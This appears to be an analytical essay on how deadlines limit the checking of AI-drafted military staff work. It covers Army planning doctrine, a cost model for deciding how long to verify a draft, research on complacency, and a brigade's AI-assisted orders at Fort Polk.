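# Time pressure in military planning and the checking of AI-drafted staff work

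## How planning deadlines limit the time for checking

A military staff consists of officers and enlisted specialists who help a commander plan and run operations. They gather facts, work out what those facts mean for the mission, propose plans, and write orders for subordinate units. Some staffs now have a language model, a computer program that produces text on request and sometimes makes mistakes, do part of the writing. Someone must then decide how closely to check the draft before a deadline. Time spent checking leaves less time for other planning work or for subordinate units to do their own planning. Most of the public evidence on how staffs handle this is American, and many of the relevant experiments used civilians.

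### Staffs and their estimates

Staffs divide their work by subject, with one section following the enemy, another handling supply, and so on. Each section keeps a staff estimate, an assessment of how the facts in its field affect the mission. The U.S. Army calls it a running estimate because the section revises it whenever facts change or assumptions fail. The standard format in the Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) includes facts and assumptions, the mission, the candidate plans, an analysis and comparison of those plans from the section's point of view, and recommendations. A supply section might record how much fuel the unit holds, assume that a certain road stays open, and conclude that it can support one plan but not another.

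Staff officers summarize their sections' estimates for the commander, draw on them when they test a plan, and copy key information into the annexes of the order, the attachments that cover subjects such as supply or artillery. Commanders normally do not sign those annexes, although the U.S. Army wants them to review each one before signing the order. A wrong fuel figure can therefore get from a section's notes to units in the field after very few people have looked at it. The risk grows when time is short, because a hurried staff reuses whatever analysis it already has. The Army says that "the importance of running estimates increases as time decreases."

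### The seven steps

U.S. Army headquarters with a staff use the military decision-making process (MDMP) to turn a mission from a higher headquarters into an order. In 2022 the Army moved its description of the process into a new manual, FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, which replaced the planning chapters of the 2014 manual. The steps below are from the 2014 version.

1. Receipt of mission. The headquarters alerts its staff, collects maps, orders and current estimates, and works out how much time it has. It sends its subordinates a first warning order, a short notice of what kind of operation is coming, where, and on what timeline.
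2. Mission analysis. The staff studies the higher headquarters' order, lists the tasks in it, examines the enemy and the terrain, and identifies facts and assumptions. It briefs the commander, who then gives guidance for the plan, and a second warning order goes out. The Army ranks this as the most important step, on the ground that no later planning can solve a problem the staff has not understood.
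3. Course of action development. Planners sketch one or more courses of action (COAs), each a candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. A COA has to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete, and clearly different from the others.
4. COA analysis, or wargaming. The staff talks each COA through from start to finish, with the enemy's likely reactions, looking for what can go wrong and for decisions the commander will have to make.
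5. COA comparison. The staff sections rank the COAs against weighted criteria. They propose the criteria back in mission analysis, before anyone has a favorite plan to defend.
6. COA approval. The commander chooses, and says how much risk is acceptable. A third warning order follows.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the full order, the commander approves it, and the planners hand it over to the people who will run the operation.

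The clearest checks come in the last step. In reconciliation, as the Army calls it, the staff reads through its own order and attachments for gaps and contradictions. In the crosswalk, it compares the order with those of the higher and neighboring commanders. Both checks only compare documents with each other, so if the staff has copied the same wrong bridge capacity into every annex, the order is consistent and passes. The chief of staff (in smaller units, the executive officer) is responsible for quality control over the whole process and also writes and enforces the staff's timetable, so the same person has to handle the conflict between a careful check and a deadline.

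### One-third for the headquarters, two-thirds for everyone below

A headquarters cannot use all the available time for its own planning, because subordinate units need time to make their own plans, rehearse, inspect equipment and move. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, which the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2023) takes from FM 5-0, a commander uses one-third of the time before execution for planning and leaves two-thirds to subordinate units. In the 2014 manual, two-thirds is the minimum.

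Each level applies the rule to whatever time it receives, which can be months or hours. The training directorate behind the fact sheet uses it for yearly training plans. A brigade that publishes its guidance nine months ahead leaves its battalions three months to plan, the companies then get two, and company guidance appears four months before the training year. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, applies the rule to an imaginary captain whose company has to move in three hours. The captain gets one hour: five minutes to receive the mission and warn the platoons, 25 for a tentative plan and reconnaissance, 20 to complete the plan and 10 to issue the order. In Perez's view, leaders should take no more than a third of the time even when they have only a few hours. The schedule still includes a check at the start of the last ten minutes, when the captain hears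 the platoons' status before giving the order, so that there is still time to change the plan if somebody misunderstood something.

Suppose a brigade receives a mission 72 hours before execution. The brigade commands several battalions, each battalion has several companies, and each company has several platoons. The brigade may use a third of the time, or 24 hours, which leaves 48. Its battalions take 16 of those hours, and their companies take a third of the remaining 32, or about 11. The platoons have about 21 hours left.

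The brigade staff has 24 hours to complete seven steps. Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, cites FM 5-0 in *Planning* for the suggestion that mission analysis should take 30 percent of the available time and COA development 20 percent. Mission analysis would therefore get a little over seven hours and COA development just under five. The other five steps, including wargaming and writing the order, would share the remaining twelve.

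If the brigade runs three hours late, perhaps because it reviewed a long draft estimate line by line, the effect depends on how the levels below it react.

| Level | On schedule | Brigade 3 hours late, others keep to one-third | Brigade 3 hours late, others keep their planned hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 24 h | 27 h | 27 h |
| Battalions | 16 h | 15 h | 16 h |
| Companies | 10 h 40 min | 10 h | 10 h 40 min |
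| Platoons | 21 h 20 min | 20 h | 18 h 20 min |

If everyone follows the rule, each battalion loses an hour, each company 40 minutes and each platoon an hour and 20 minutes. If the battalions and companies instead take all the time they had expected to have, the platoons lose all three hours.

Losing an hour and 20 minutes out of 21 hours matters to the platoons because their time is already committed. The 2014 manual has a sample schedule for an infantry company that receives its battalion's order at 10:00 and attacks at 06:00 the next morning. Platoon leaders issue their orders at 16:30. Squad leaders repeat the plan back to them at 17:45, the soldiers eat at 18:00 and rehearse at 19:00, platoon inspections start at 21:00, and the company moves at 02:00. An 80-minute delay has to shorten something in that schedule, and it could be the two hours set aside for rehearsal before the inspections.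 The U.S. Army lists finding weaknesses in the plan as one purpose of a rehearsal. So a brigade that overruns to check an estimate may be cutting short another check, made by the people who know best whether the plan will work on the ground. But one correction at brigade can also save every platoon from having to find the same mistake.

The table is also based on each level waiting for the one above to finish planning. Good headquarters avoid this through parallel planning, in which warning orders let subordinates start early. According to the Army's manual, a spoken warning order now saves more time than a written one an hour later. Where parallel planning works, a late final order mostly confirms what subordinates have already worked out, and a three-hour delay sets them back less than the table suggests. Where the final order changes their tasks, they have to plan again with less time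 left. Parallel planning also shortens the time for checking, because the first warning orders leave the headquarters long before reconciliation and crosswalk, and units may start moving on them. Staff have to catch an error in a warning order within the first hours, or subordinates will build on it.

### What a shortened process leaves out

*Bridging the Chasm*, a study of how the Army's planning doctrine changed, describes a wave of complaints from 1997 to 2001 that the full MDMP was too slow. It finds that the Army had added alternative methods by 2012. One method for use during an operation is the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP). The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook of Army doctrine, breaks it into five steps. The staff compares the situation with the existing order, determines what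 decision the difference calls for, develops a COA, refines and validates it, and puts it into effect, normally through a fragmentary order, which changes part of an order already in force.

Staffs use the MDMP to find the best solution and the RDSP to find a timely and effective one that fits the commander's intent, the short statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. Leaders using the RDSP save time by not drawing up decision criteria or comparing COAs, and they and their staff may do much of the analysis in their heads. The method keeps one explicit check, in which the staff tests whether the new COA is feasible, suitable and acceptable. Division headquarters use both methods. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in large-scale combat operations, advises the cell that refines the plan from day to day to use standard MDMP steps or the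 RDSP.

A staff can also shorten the military decision-making process (MDMP) itself. According to the U.S. Army, the technique that saves the most time is for the commander to order a single course of action, wargame it mentally and pass it to the staff to refine. The Army reserves this for cases where time is severely limited.

Doctrine presents course of action (COA) comparison and wargaming as ways to choose and improve a plan.

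[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "Doctrine presents COA comparison", contains a garbled sentence. Delete it; the next paragraph replaces it.]

Doctrine presents COA comparison and wargaming as ways to choose and improve a plan. They also appear to test the estimates behind the plan, though this is an inference from how the steps work. Suppose the supply estimate overstates the fuel on hand. In a wargame, the supply officer has to say how much fuel the tanks have left after each move, which has a good chance of exposing the shortfall. In a comparison, several sections judge the same COAs side by side, and one may question a claim that doesn't fit what it knows. Staffs don't schedule either step as a check on the estimates, so when they cut one, they don't notice that they have lost a check.

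*Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reports that most trainers at the Army's combat training centers agree that omitting a step entirely often degrades mission success. It adds that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues. This is consistent with the inference but does not prove it, because a unit that skips its wargame also loses coordination between its parts, and the trainers' judgment does not separate that loss from the loss of checking.

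### Why staffs run late, and what late repair costs

Pitts spent years watching units plan, partly as an observer and trainer at Hohenfels, the Army's training area in Germany. The staffs there had usually just formed and were using the MDMP for the first or second time. They lacked standard procedures and ready-made formats, complained about the process, and tried to shorten it. As a result, Pitts writes, they "consistently denied subordinate echelons their two-thirds of the time", and their orders still lacked detail. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, describes the same inexperience in battalion staffs, including among the officers who are supposed to teach the others.

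Wargames also suffered, because they tended to happen in the middle of the night and tired participants soon answered "no change" at each turn. Pitts lists the problems this causes in execution, such as mortars that run out of ammunition because nobody planned what would trigger resupply. As a remedy, Pitts proposes asking "Are you sure?" and naming something specific, which is effectively a check.

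But more time does not guarantee a better plan. One airborne battalion wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance, yet the plan for the airfield itself was little more than a route and a circle on the map. In the review afterward, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used, and they produced a much better one in 15 minutes.

A gap in a plan is harder to fix the later somebody finds it. A commander who spots one at the COA briefing can have it fixed easily. One that emerges when subordinates brief the plan back is inconvenient but fixable. One found at the rehearsal is awkward, though a fragmentary order can still repair the plan. Repair is harder still during execution, and some gaps surface only in the review after the fight. Pitts presents this as a concept drawn from experience and does not measure it, but the order is hard to dispute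 because at each later stage more people have already acted on the mistake.

Subordinate commanders can end up fixing the gaps in a plan, as they did before one night attack at Hohenfels. As the rehearsal ended, a company commander asked in what order the four companies would march along the only route to the objective. The battalion's senior officers had overlooked this, so they devised an answer on the spot and left. The company commanders stayed behind and settled the other gaps among themselves, including who would fire where. None of that coordination reached the battalion's leaders.

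### What a language model changes

Much staff writing follows fixed formats, so a language model can help with it. Given the higher headquarters' order and the unit's data, the model can draft a task list, a mission statement, an estimate or a warning order in minutes. A brigade staff at Fort Polk, Louisiana, has used AI to help with orders that took 23 hours. A complete first draft would clearly help the inexperienced staffs Pitts describes.

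A complete draft can still lack analysis. In one of Pitts's examples, an immature staff finds a river crossing in its orders and simply writes "conduct river crossing" on the task list, while a mature staff asks where the river is narrow enough and the banks suitable for a bridge. Pitts also criticizes intelligence officers who present guesses about the enemy as if they had read the enemy's orders, and wants known and assumed positions shown in different colors. A model's draft can have both faults and still read well, so the staff that would gain most from it may be the least able to see what is wrong with it.

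Checking, or verification, means comparing the draft with its sources, with calculations or with expert knowledge to find errors. Some checks take seconds. As a young company commander, Pitts saw an operations officer pick a firing position on the map and pointed out that a large hill stood between it and the objective. Other checks take hours because someone has to trace each figure back to a report. A missed error is one that gets past the check and reaches the people who act on it.

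The loss from each extra minute of checking is the value of what the staff and its subordinates would otherwise have done with that minute. The Army's 2014 manual lists uses for time saved during planning, which give a fair idea of what checking could displace: refining the plan, wargaming in more detail, preparing for other turns of events, rehearsing, and giving subordinates more time. Three hours of checking during mission analysis would use about two-fifths of the time for that step. Adding three hours at the end would cause the losses shown in the table.

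Rational under-verification means checking less than one would with unlimited time, because the time needed for further checking is worth more than catching the errors it would probably find. A staff might verify the fuel figures and the bridge capacity in a draft but not the background paragraph. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often such drafts are wrong, how much damage a missed error does, and how valuable the time is. A simple model can make this comparison exact. Systematic overreliance means repeatedly checking less than those three factors justify, when the staff could have known them.

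The two can look identical on any one night, when a tired officer reads half the draft and sends it on. They differ in what the staff knew or could have found out, which depends on whether anyone reports errors back to them. If company commanders quietly fix a faulty AI-drafted order, as they fixed the human-written one at Hohenfels, the headquarters doesn't learn of the errors and has no reason to check the next draft more closely.

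## A cost model of checking under a deadline

An officer who sends on a half-read draft saves minutes now and risks an error later. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when that is worth doing. Lijo is an independent researcher who writes about AI in office work, and the paper has no military data. But the calculation needs only four numbers, and a staff could make a rough estimate of each:

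- q, the probability that the draft contains an error that matters
- κ (the Greek letter kappa), the average time in minutes that it takes to find the error if there is one
- R, the minutes it takes to repair the error once somebody has found it
- c, the cost of a missed error, in minutes of work for whoever has to deal with it later

The checker then chooses V, the number of minutes to spend on the check. If the draft contains an error, the check finds it with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ). With κ = 5, a five-minute check finds 63 percent of errors, a ten-minute check 86 percent and a fifteen-minute check 95 percent. Each further five minutes catches 63 percent of the remaining errors.

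Lijo takes this curve from B. O. Koopman's *Search and Screening* (1946), a US Navy report that summarized wartime work on searching for ships and submarines. The curve describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the target is, so each minute has the same chance of success until the target is found. An officer who reads a draft for an unknown mistake is in much the same position, though one who knows where the language model usually goes wrong should find mistakes faster than the curve predicts.

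### When to start checking, and when to stop

The expected cost of a draft, leaving out the time to produce it, is the time spent checking plus the expected cost of an error:

V + q × [(chance of finding it) × R + (chance of missing it) × c]

Suppose the officer has already checked for V minutes and is wondering about one more. The probability that the draft has an error which the officer hasn't found yet is q × exp(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes, because somebody repairs it now instead of paying for it later. The extra minute is worth spending as long as

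q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1.

At the very start V is zero, and the condition becomes q > κ/(c − R). The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If drafts are wrong less often than that, even the first minute of checking costs more than it is expected to save. If they are wrong more often, the officer should go on until the two sides are equal, which happens at

V = κ ln(q / break-even rate).

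In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85 percent. A draft with a 10 percent chance of being wrong is far above that rate, and the best check for it lasts 12.3 minutes. The twelfth minute of checking saves an expected 1.2 minutes, while a thirteenth would save slightly less than one. The check reduces the expected total time from 60 minutes to about 18, with 12 spent on checking, one on repairs and five on errors that still get through.

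### Better AI saves time before it reduces missed errors

The officer stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to the break-even rate. That rate depends on κ, c and R. The quality of the draft doesn't change it, but the officer reaches it sooner when the draft has fewer errors.

| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% |
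| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A staff that gets a much better language model and checks sensibly should therefore expect to finish earlier and send out about as many errors as before. The number of missed errors falls only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time.

Making drafts easier to check reduces missed errors. Suppose each figure in the draft links to its source report, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. For a draft with a 10 percent error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the chance of a missed error falls by half, to 0.42 percent. Halving the error rate instead would cut the checking time to 8.9 minutes but leave the chance of a missed error unchanged.

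Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers, whose conditions are easier to control than people's. A language model checked briefs containing nine financial figures each, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The early lookups helped most, as on Koopman's curve, but that curve never reaches 100 percent, whereas this search could be completed.

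In a second experiment, the reviewer was given the true error rate and chose how many lookups to make. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 percent. In 96 percent of the 120 reviews, it looked up either nothing or everything. It looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, and everything in all reviews at 10 percent or higher. It therefore switched to full checks near the break-even rate instead of gradually checking more. It missed no errors when it checked every line. The experiment covers one AI reviewer that was given explicit time values, and Lijo draws no direct conclusion about people.

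Staff work contains both kinds of search. A table of fuel figures resembles Lijo's briefs, because an officer can finish checking it by tracing every number. Checking a judgment about what the enemy will do has no definite end, so Koopman's curve probably describes it better. The exact formulas depend on the shape of the curve. When Lijo tried other shapes, checking time no longer followed the logarithm and missed errors no longer stayed constant, but less trust in the draft still never led to shorter checks.

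### How expensive review can be

Five minutes to find an error is plausible for a short warning order, but longer documents take longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, reports an average of 404 minutes for an experienced professional to complete a task and 109 minutes for a grader's review. The professionals reported their own task times, which other experts in the occupation validated. Software recorded the review times, counting only the first time a grader saw each task.

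Graders in that study ranked two or more pieces of work against each other rather than checking one draft for errors, and the tasks were civilian office work. Still, the 109 minutes of review is 27 percent of the 404 minutes the work takes by hand. As Lijo points out, a workflow in which an expert reviews everything therefore cannot be more than about 3.7 times as fast as working by hand, even if the AI is instant and perfect. GPT-5's drafts beat the human expert's 39 percent of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that using it would make the work only 1.12 times as fast, assuming the expert redoes every task where the draft falls short. If experts could accept nine drafts in ten, the same formula would give 2.6 times. Newer AI raises the acceptance rate but does not shorten the review.

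If the same ratio held for a brigade that needs a little over seven hours for mission analysis, reviewing an AI-drafted version would take about two hours. A staff with less time would have to choose which parts to read.

Slower review also lets more errors through, even with the best check. Suppose κ is 40 minutes instead of 5, so that a 109-minute review finds 93 percent of errors. The break-even rate rises to 6.8 percent. The best check of a draft with a 10 percent error rate now takes 15.5 minutes, only slightly longer than before. After that check, 6.8 percent of such drafts still go out with an error, eight times as many as when κ is 5 minutes.

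### Putting a price on planning time

The value of a minute varies for a staff whose subordinates are waiting for an order, but Lijo treats all minutes as equally valuable. The following extension, which is not in Lijo's paper, weights each minute of planning time by λ (lambda), its value in minutes of an ordinary working day. On a quiet day λ is 1. If λ is 4, a minute of delay does as much harm as losing four ordinary minutes.

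Checking now costs λV and a repair costs λR, while c stays in ordinary minutes. The same reasoning as before gives

break-even rate = λκ / (c − λR),

and the best checking time is still κ ln(q / break-even rate). (If λR is as large as c, repairing an error costs at least as much as living with it, and checking is pointless.) For a draft with a 10 percent error rate, κ = 5 and R = 10, the results are as follows.

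| Price of a minute (λ) | Cost of a missed error (c) | Break-even rate | Best checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.85% | 12.3 min |
| 4 | 600 | 3.6% | 5.1 min |
| 10 | 600 | 10% | none |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.7% | 8.8 min |
| 4 | 2,400 | 0.85% | 12.3 min |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.85% | 12.3 min |

The first three rows show how under-verification can be rational. The draft is equally likely to be wrong in all three. A staff that checks for 12 minutes on a quiet day is right to check for five when time is four times as valuable, and to send the draft out unread when time is ten times as valuable. As checking decreases, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises from 0.85 percent to 3.6 percent and then to the full 10 percent.

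The last two rows show why time pressure alone doesn't justify checking less. If the deadline increases the harm from a missed error and the value of time by the same proportion, λ cancels out of the formula and the staff should check for as long as they would on a quiet day.

Deadlines often make errors more harmful. A company commander who discovers a wrong bridge capacity at the rehearsal has to replan with time as scarce as the brigade's. A short deadline also gives subordinates fewer chances to notice the mistake, so more mistakes reach execution. If a missed error did eight times as much harm and each minute were worth four times as much, the best length for a check would rise to nearly 16 minutes.

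Other errors do about the same harm whatever the deadline. A fuel truck sent to the wrong place wastes the same fuel whether the staff had three hours or three days to plan. Sometimes delay is the main danger, for example when the enemy is about to withdraw. A staff that skips a check therefore has to show that time had become more valuable relative to the harm from errors. Saying "we were in a hurry" is not enough, because it leaves out that harm.

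Time pressure can even increase the effort worth spending. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person with limited attention who gets accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine at no effort. In this model, the machine always improves the person's overall accuracy, though it can make some kinds of error, such as false alarms, more frequent. It can also lead the person to think harder, and this happens when the person is most stretched, for instance by time pressure or several tasks at once.

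A supply officer with ten minutes and five possible routes might pick the usual one. If a reliable tool rules out three of them, comparing the last two becomes feasible and worth the effort. This example is only one way to read a mathematical result that Boyacı and colleagues derive for accurate machine input, whereas Lijo's officer has a draft that may be wrong. Still, a staff that uses AI to narrow a question may sensibly work harder on what remains, so a deadline does not automatically reduce effort.

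### Dividing a fixed number of minutes

Often the chief of staff can't choose the total checking time, only how to divide it. Suppose three AI-drafted estimates arrive together, with error rates of 20, 5 and 1 percent. A missed error would do equal harm in each, and κ is 5 minutes for all three. The available time is for checking only.

Koopman solved the general version of this problem in a 1957 paper on how to distribute a search over several places. The searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be, and should leave every searched place with the same remaining chance of containing it. With the three estimates, the checker should start with the one most likely to be wrong and work on it alone until its remaining chance of error has fallen to 5 percent, which takes about seven minutes. The checker should then divide the time between the first and second estimates, and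 start on the third only when both are down to 1 percent, 23 minutes after the start.

| Time available | 20% estimate | 5% estimate | 1% estimate | Missed errors per 100 sets | Missed errors if split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 min | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| 15 min | 11 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 9.6 |

With five minutes for checking, it is best to spend them all on the first estimate. With fifteen, the best division is about 11, 4 and 0 minutes. An equal split misses nearly twice as many errors as that, though it looks fair to the three sections. The exact minutes matter much less than the ranking of the estimates. A chief of staff who divided the 15 minutes in proportion to the error rates, giving roughly 11.5, 3 and 0.5 minutes, would miss 5.7 errors per hundred sets, only slightly more than with the best division.

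A fixed time budget also implies a price of time, λ, even if nobody has set one. With c = 600 and R = 10, a five-minute budget is right only if λ is about 7.7, and a fifteen-minute budget only if λ is about 2.6. A commander who thinks 7.7 is far too high for an ordinary evening can conclude that the staff needs more than five minutes for checking.

### What counts as complacency

The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki addressed a similar problem in 2000, writing about people who monitor automated equipment. Investigators tend to call an operator complacent after a missed failure. Moray and Inagaki argued that complacency means monitoring less often than the best possible strategy requires, and that a miss alone doesn't show this, because even an operator following that strategy will miss some failures. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their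 warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

By the numbers above, an officer who checks for the right time still sends out an error in about one draft in 118 on a quiet day, and one in 28 when λ is 4. A clean record is also weak evidence of good checking. If 10 percent of drafts contain errors, a staff that never checks them has about a one-in-three chance of sending out ten without an error.

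The weakness of this definition, described in SKYbrary's aviation safety entry *Complacency*, is that the best monitoring rate is very hard to determine, and without it nobody can show that an operator fell short. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply that rate for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It calculates a cost for how participants divided their attention and compares it with the lowest possible cost. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost than the optimum, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

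The best strategy in that flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, but in Lijo's model it depends heavily on the error rate. These are solutions to different problems, so a staff can't use the flight simulation's standard and has to work out its own. A document is easier to deal with than a cockpit because it doesn't change while someone reads it. An investigator would need records of many drafts and checks to show systematic overreliance, and one bad order is very little evidence of it.

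### Objections to the model

An officer may reply that nobody can put a price on a missed error in war. The formula can run the other way, however, and then it needs only a comparison. Checking pays when

c > λ(κ/q + R).

On a quiet day, the right-hand side is 60 minutes for a draft with a 10 percent error rate, so the staff only has to decide whether a missed error would do more harm than losing an hour. A wrong bridge capacity clearly would, but a clumsy background paragraph would not. The threshold rises to four hours when λ is 4 and to ten hours when λ is 10.

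Lijo uses the same method in civilian work to avoid having to estimate the harm an error does. In one experiment, consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer was less harmful than losing about 47 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that. The method can't settle a case in which a missed error might lose anything from ten minutes to a platoon, because the threshold lies within that range and the commander has to judge. But staffs already make such judgments whenever they set a deadline, and with the threshold they at least know what they are judging.

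Lijo assumes at most one error per draft, and the three-estimate example assumes that errors occur independently in each draft. In practice, errors can be linked. A language model that misreads the start time in the higher headquarters' order may put the wrong time into every estimate, and reconciliation won't expose the error because all the documents give the same time.

A shared error does more damage, but one check can find it for everyone. If the same mistake would waste 600 minutes in each of three estimates, c is 1,800, and the best check of the common source takes about 18 minutes. Three separate checks would take 37 minutes in total. Staffs should therefore check the inputs that several drafts share before they check the drafts. The simple model is most misleading after a check finds one error, because that error makes others more likely, so staffs should keep looking.

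An average can also obscure a few very large losses. Suppose 97 of every 100 errors waste an hour each and the other three waste 300 hours each. The average is about 600 minutes, as in Lijo's example, but the three large errors account for nine-tenths of it. Such a split is plausible. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, the experts called about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used them. The study's estimates of time saved do not include the losses such mistakes would cause.

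A staff that relies on its own experience may never see a disaster, because at a 10 percent error rate one would occur only about once in 333 drafts. Until then, every error the staff meets loses it an hour, so it sets c at 60, a tenth of the correct value. From that it correctly calculates a break-even rate of 10 percent, and it stops checking.

The remedy is to set checking time by item instead of by document. Suppose dangerous errors can occur only in a fifth of the draft, such as the positions of friendly units and the timing of artillery fire, and that an error there takes a minute to find on average. Four minutes on those items leave a dangerous error in about one draft in 18,000. The rest of the draft warrants less than a minute. The whole check takes about five minutes, compared with 12 for an even reading of everything, and misses fewer dangerous errors but many more of the one-hour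 errors. For losses so grave that no average seems acceptable, a commander can instead set a maximum probability that a dangerous error remains, and have the draft checked until the probability is below it.

Some officers will object to this whole approach because a commander has a duty to soldiers, and doesn't fulfill it by making a good bet with their lives. They are partly right, since the model doesn't determine which risks a commander may impose on others. A commander can reasonably order the staff to always verify certain items, whatever the deadline, and apply the model only to the minutes that remain. But a rule to check everything also puts soldiers at risk, because a long check would cut short the rehearsal they depend on.

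The objection has more force against staffs that count only their own losses. As Lijo notes, the harm from a missed error often falls on someone else. The brigade saves the minutes that checking would take, while a platoon suffers most of the harm from the wrong grid reference. If the brigade counts only a tenth of that harm, c falls from 600 to 60, and a draft with a 10 percent error rate goes out unread even on a quiet day. The formula gives a defensible answer only if c includes the losses of everyone who will act on the order and q comes from counting errors in past drafts instead of from a feeling that the AI is usually right.

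## A brigade staff's AI-assisted orders at Fort Polk, and other staff trials

Public accounts of staffs planning with AI give few of the numbers a cost model needs, but some describe the deadlines, the drafts and the mistakes people caught. One of the most detailed is *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), by three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division. It describes how the brigade wrote its orders with AI during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force.

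The captains don't date the exercise, but other sources place it in April 2026. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) reproduces a June press call in which the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gives that month. According to a photo caption in *Leaders from the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division (Air Assault)* (Veasley, 2026), the brigade's leaders were rehearsing in Louisiana on April 15. The Modern War Institute at West Point published the captains' account nine days later, so they had little time to reflect before writing it.

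### Three orders in about 23 hours each

The staff wrote three complete brigade operations orders, each in roughly 23 hours. The captains say this complied with the one-third/two-thirds rule, which is true if the brigade had at least 69 hours between receiving each mission and executing it. They add that most brigade staffs are considerably slower at a training center, but give no figure for those staffs.

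The captains say a full warning order reached the battalions within an hour of the division's order arriving. Bell says it took under half an hour. They may mean different orders, since there were several.

Twelve hours into a planning cycle, the captains write, the lead plans officer stood at a map with a headset on and spent 20 minutes talking through a defensive operation from start to finish, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool set up for the format of Army orders had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. If this order took 23 hours like the others, the staff had a draft by about hour 13 and ten hours left before the order was due. The captains don't say how much of that time the staff spent checking the draft.

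Bell reports that the staff spent an average of just over four hours wargaming, and credits AI with freeing the time. For the defense, the brigade's order was ready 72 hours before the usual point, which is about when the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance. The battalions put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defense held, but the brigade had also brought over 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, and nobody repeated the exercise without AI, so the result is weak evidence of the orders' quality.

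The 72-hour lead matters more for checking, because another hour spent on the order would have taken only a small part of the battalions' extra time. AI drafting can therefore make each added minute of planning less harmful to the units waiting for the order, so a staff that finishes early because of AI has a weaker case for skipping the check.

### Five uses, and the work kept for people

The staff first used AI when it received the mission. They gave the AI the division's order and supporting documents, and it listed tasks, limits on what the brigade could do, command relationships and deadlines. In mission analysis, a separate tool produced a structured draft for the staff to refine, so the operations officer came to the briefing with a working product instead of a folder of marked-up notes. The third use, which the captains consider the most consequential, was turning what the plans officer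 said into an order.

Once the plan was settled, AI also drafted warning orders, paragraphs, timelines and first versions of the tables that show which unit does what and when. Every change to a plan forces changes in all of these, and staffs normally spend a lot of effort keeping them consistent. The brigade executive officer also had an AI tool write awkward questions for the staff's synchronization meeting, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaches the obstacles 30 minutes early.

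The plans officer built the courses of action (COAs) by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The staff also kept AI away from the commander's intent, the choice of the decisive operation, the authorization of fires, the acceptance of risk and the signing of orders. The captains defend these limits as a matter of command responsibility. Bell gives a more practical reason for not using AI to develop COAs. He says language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) is broader than Bell's objection, which was to COA development. He called AI extremely helpful for mission analysis.

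Leaving COA development to people also made the later drafts easier to check, because the officers who had built the plan knew what the order should contain. If AI had also proposed the plan, they would have had much less to compare the draft with.

According to Bell, drone sensors at Fort Polk produced more than 25,000 short reports in ten days, and the intelligence section processed all of them with AI. Checking every report for one minute would have taken about 42 hours of work a day, so the section could at most have checked a sample or the most important reports. Bell doesn't say whether it did.

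### The errors that section chiefs caught

Lajeunesse and colleagues list four kinds of error in the AI's output:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines (phase lines are named lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement)
- invented names for control measures, the lines, points and areas that an order uses to direct units
- time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

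The captains write that the section chiefs found the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. Nothing in the writing pointed to the errors, since it was polished and in the correct style.

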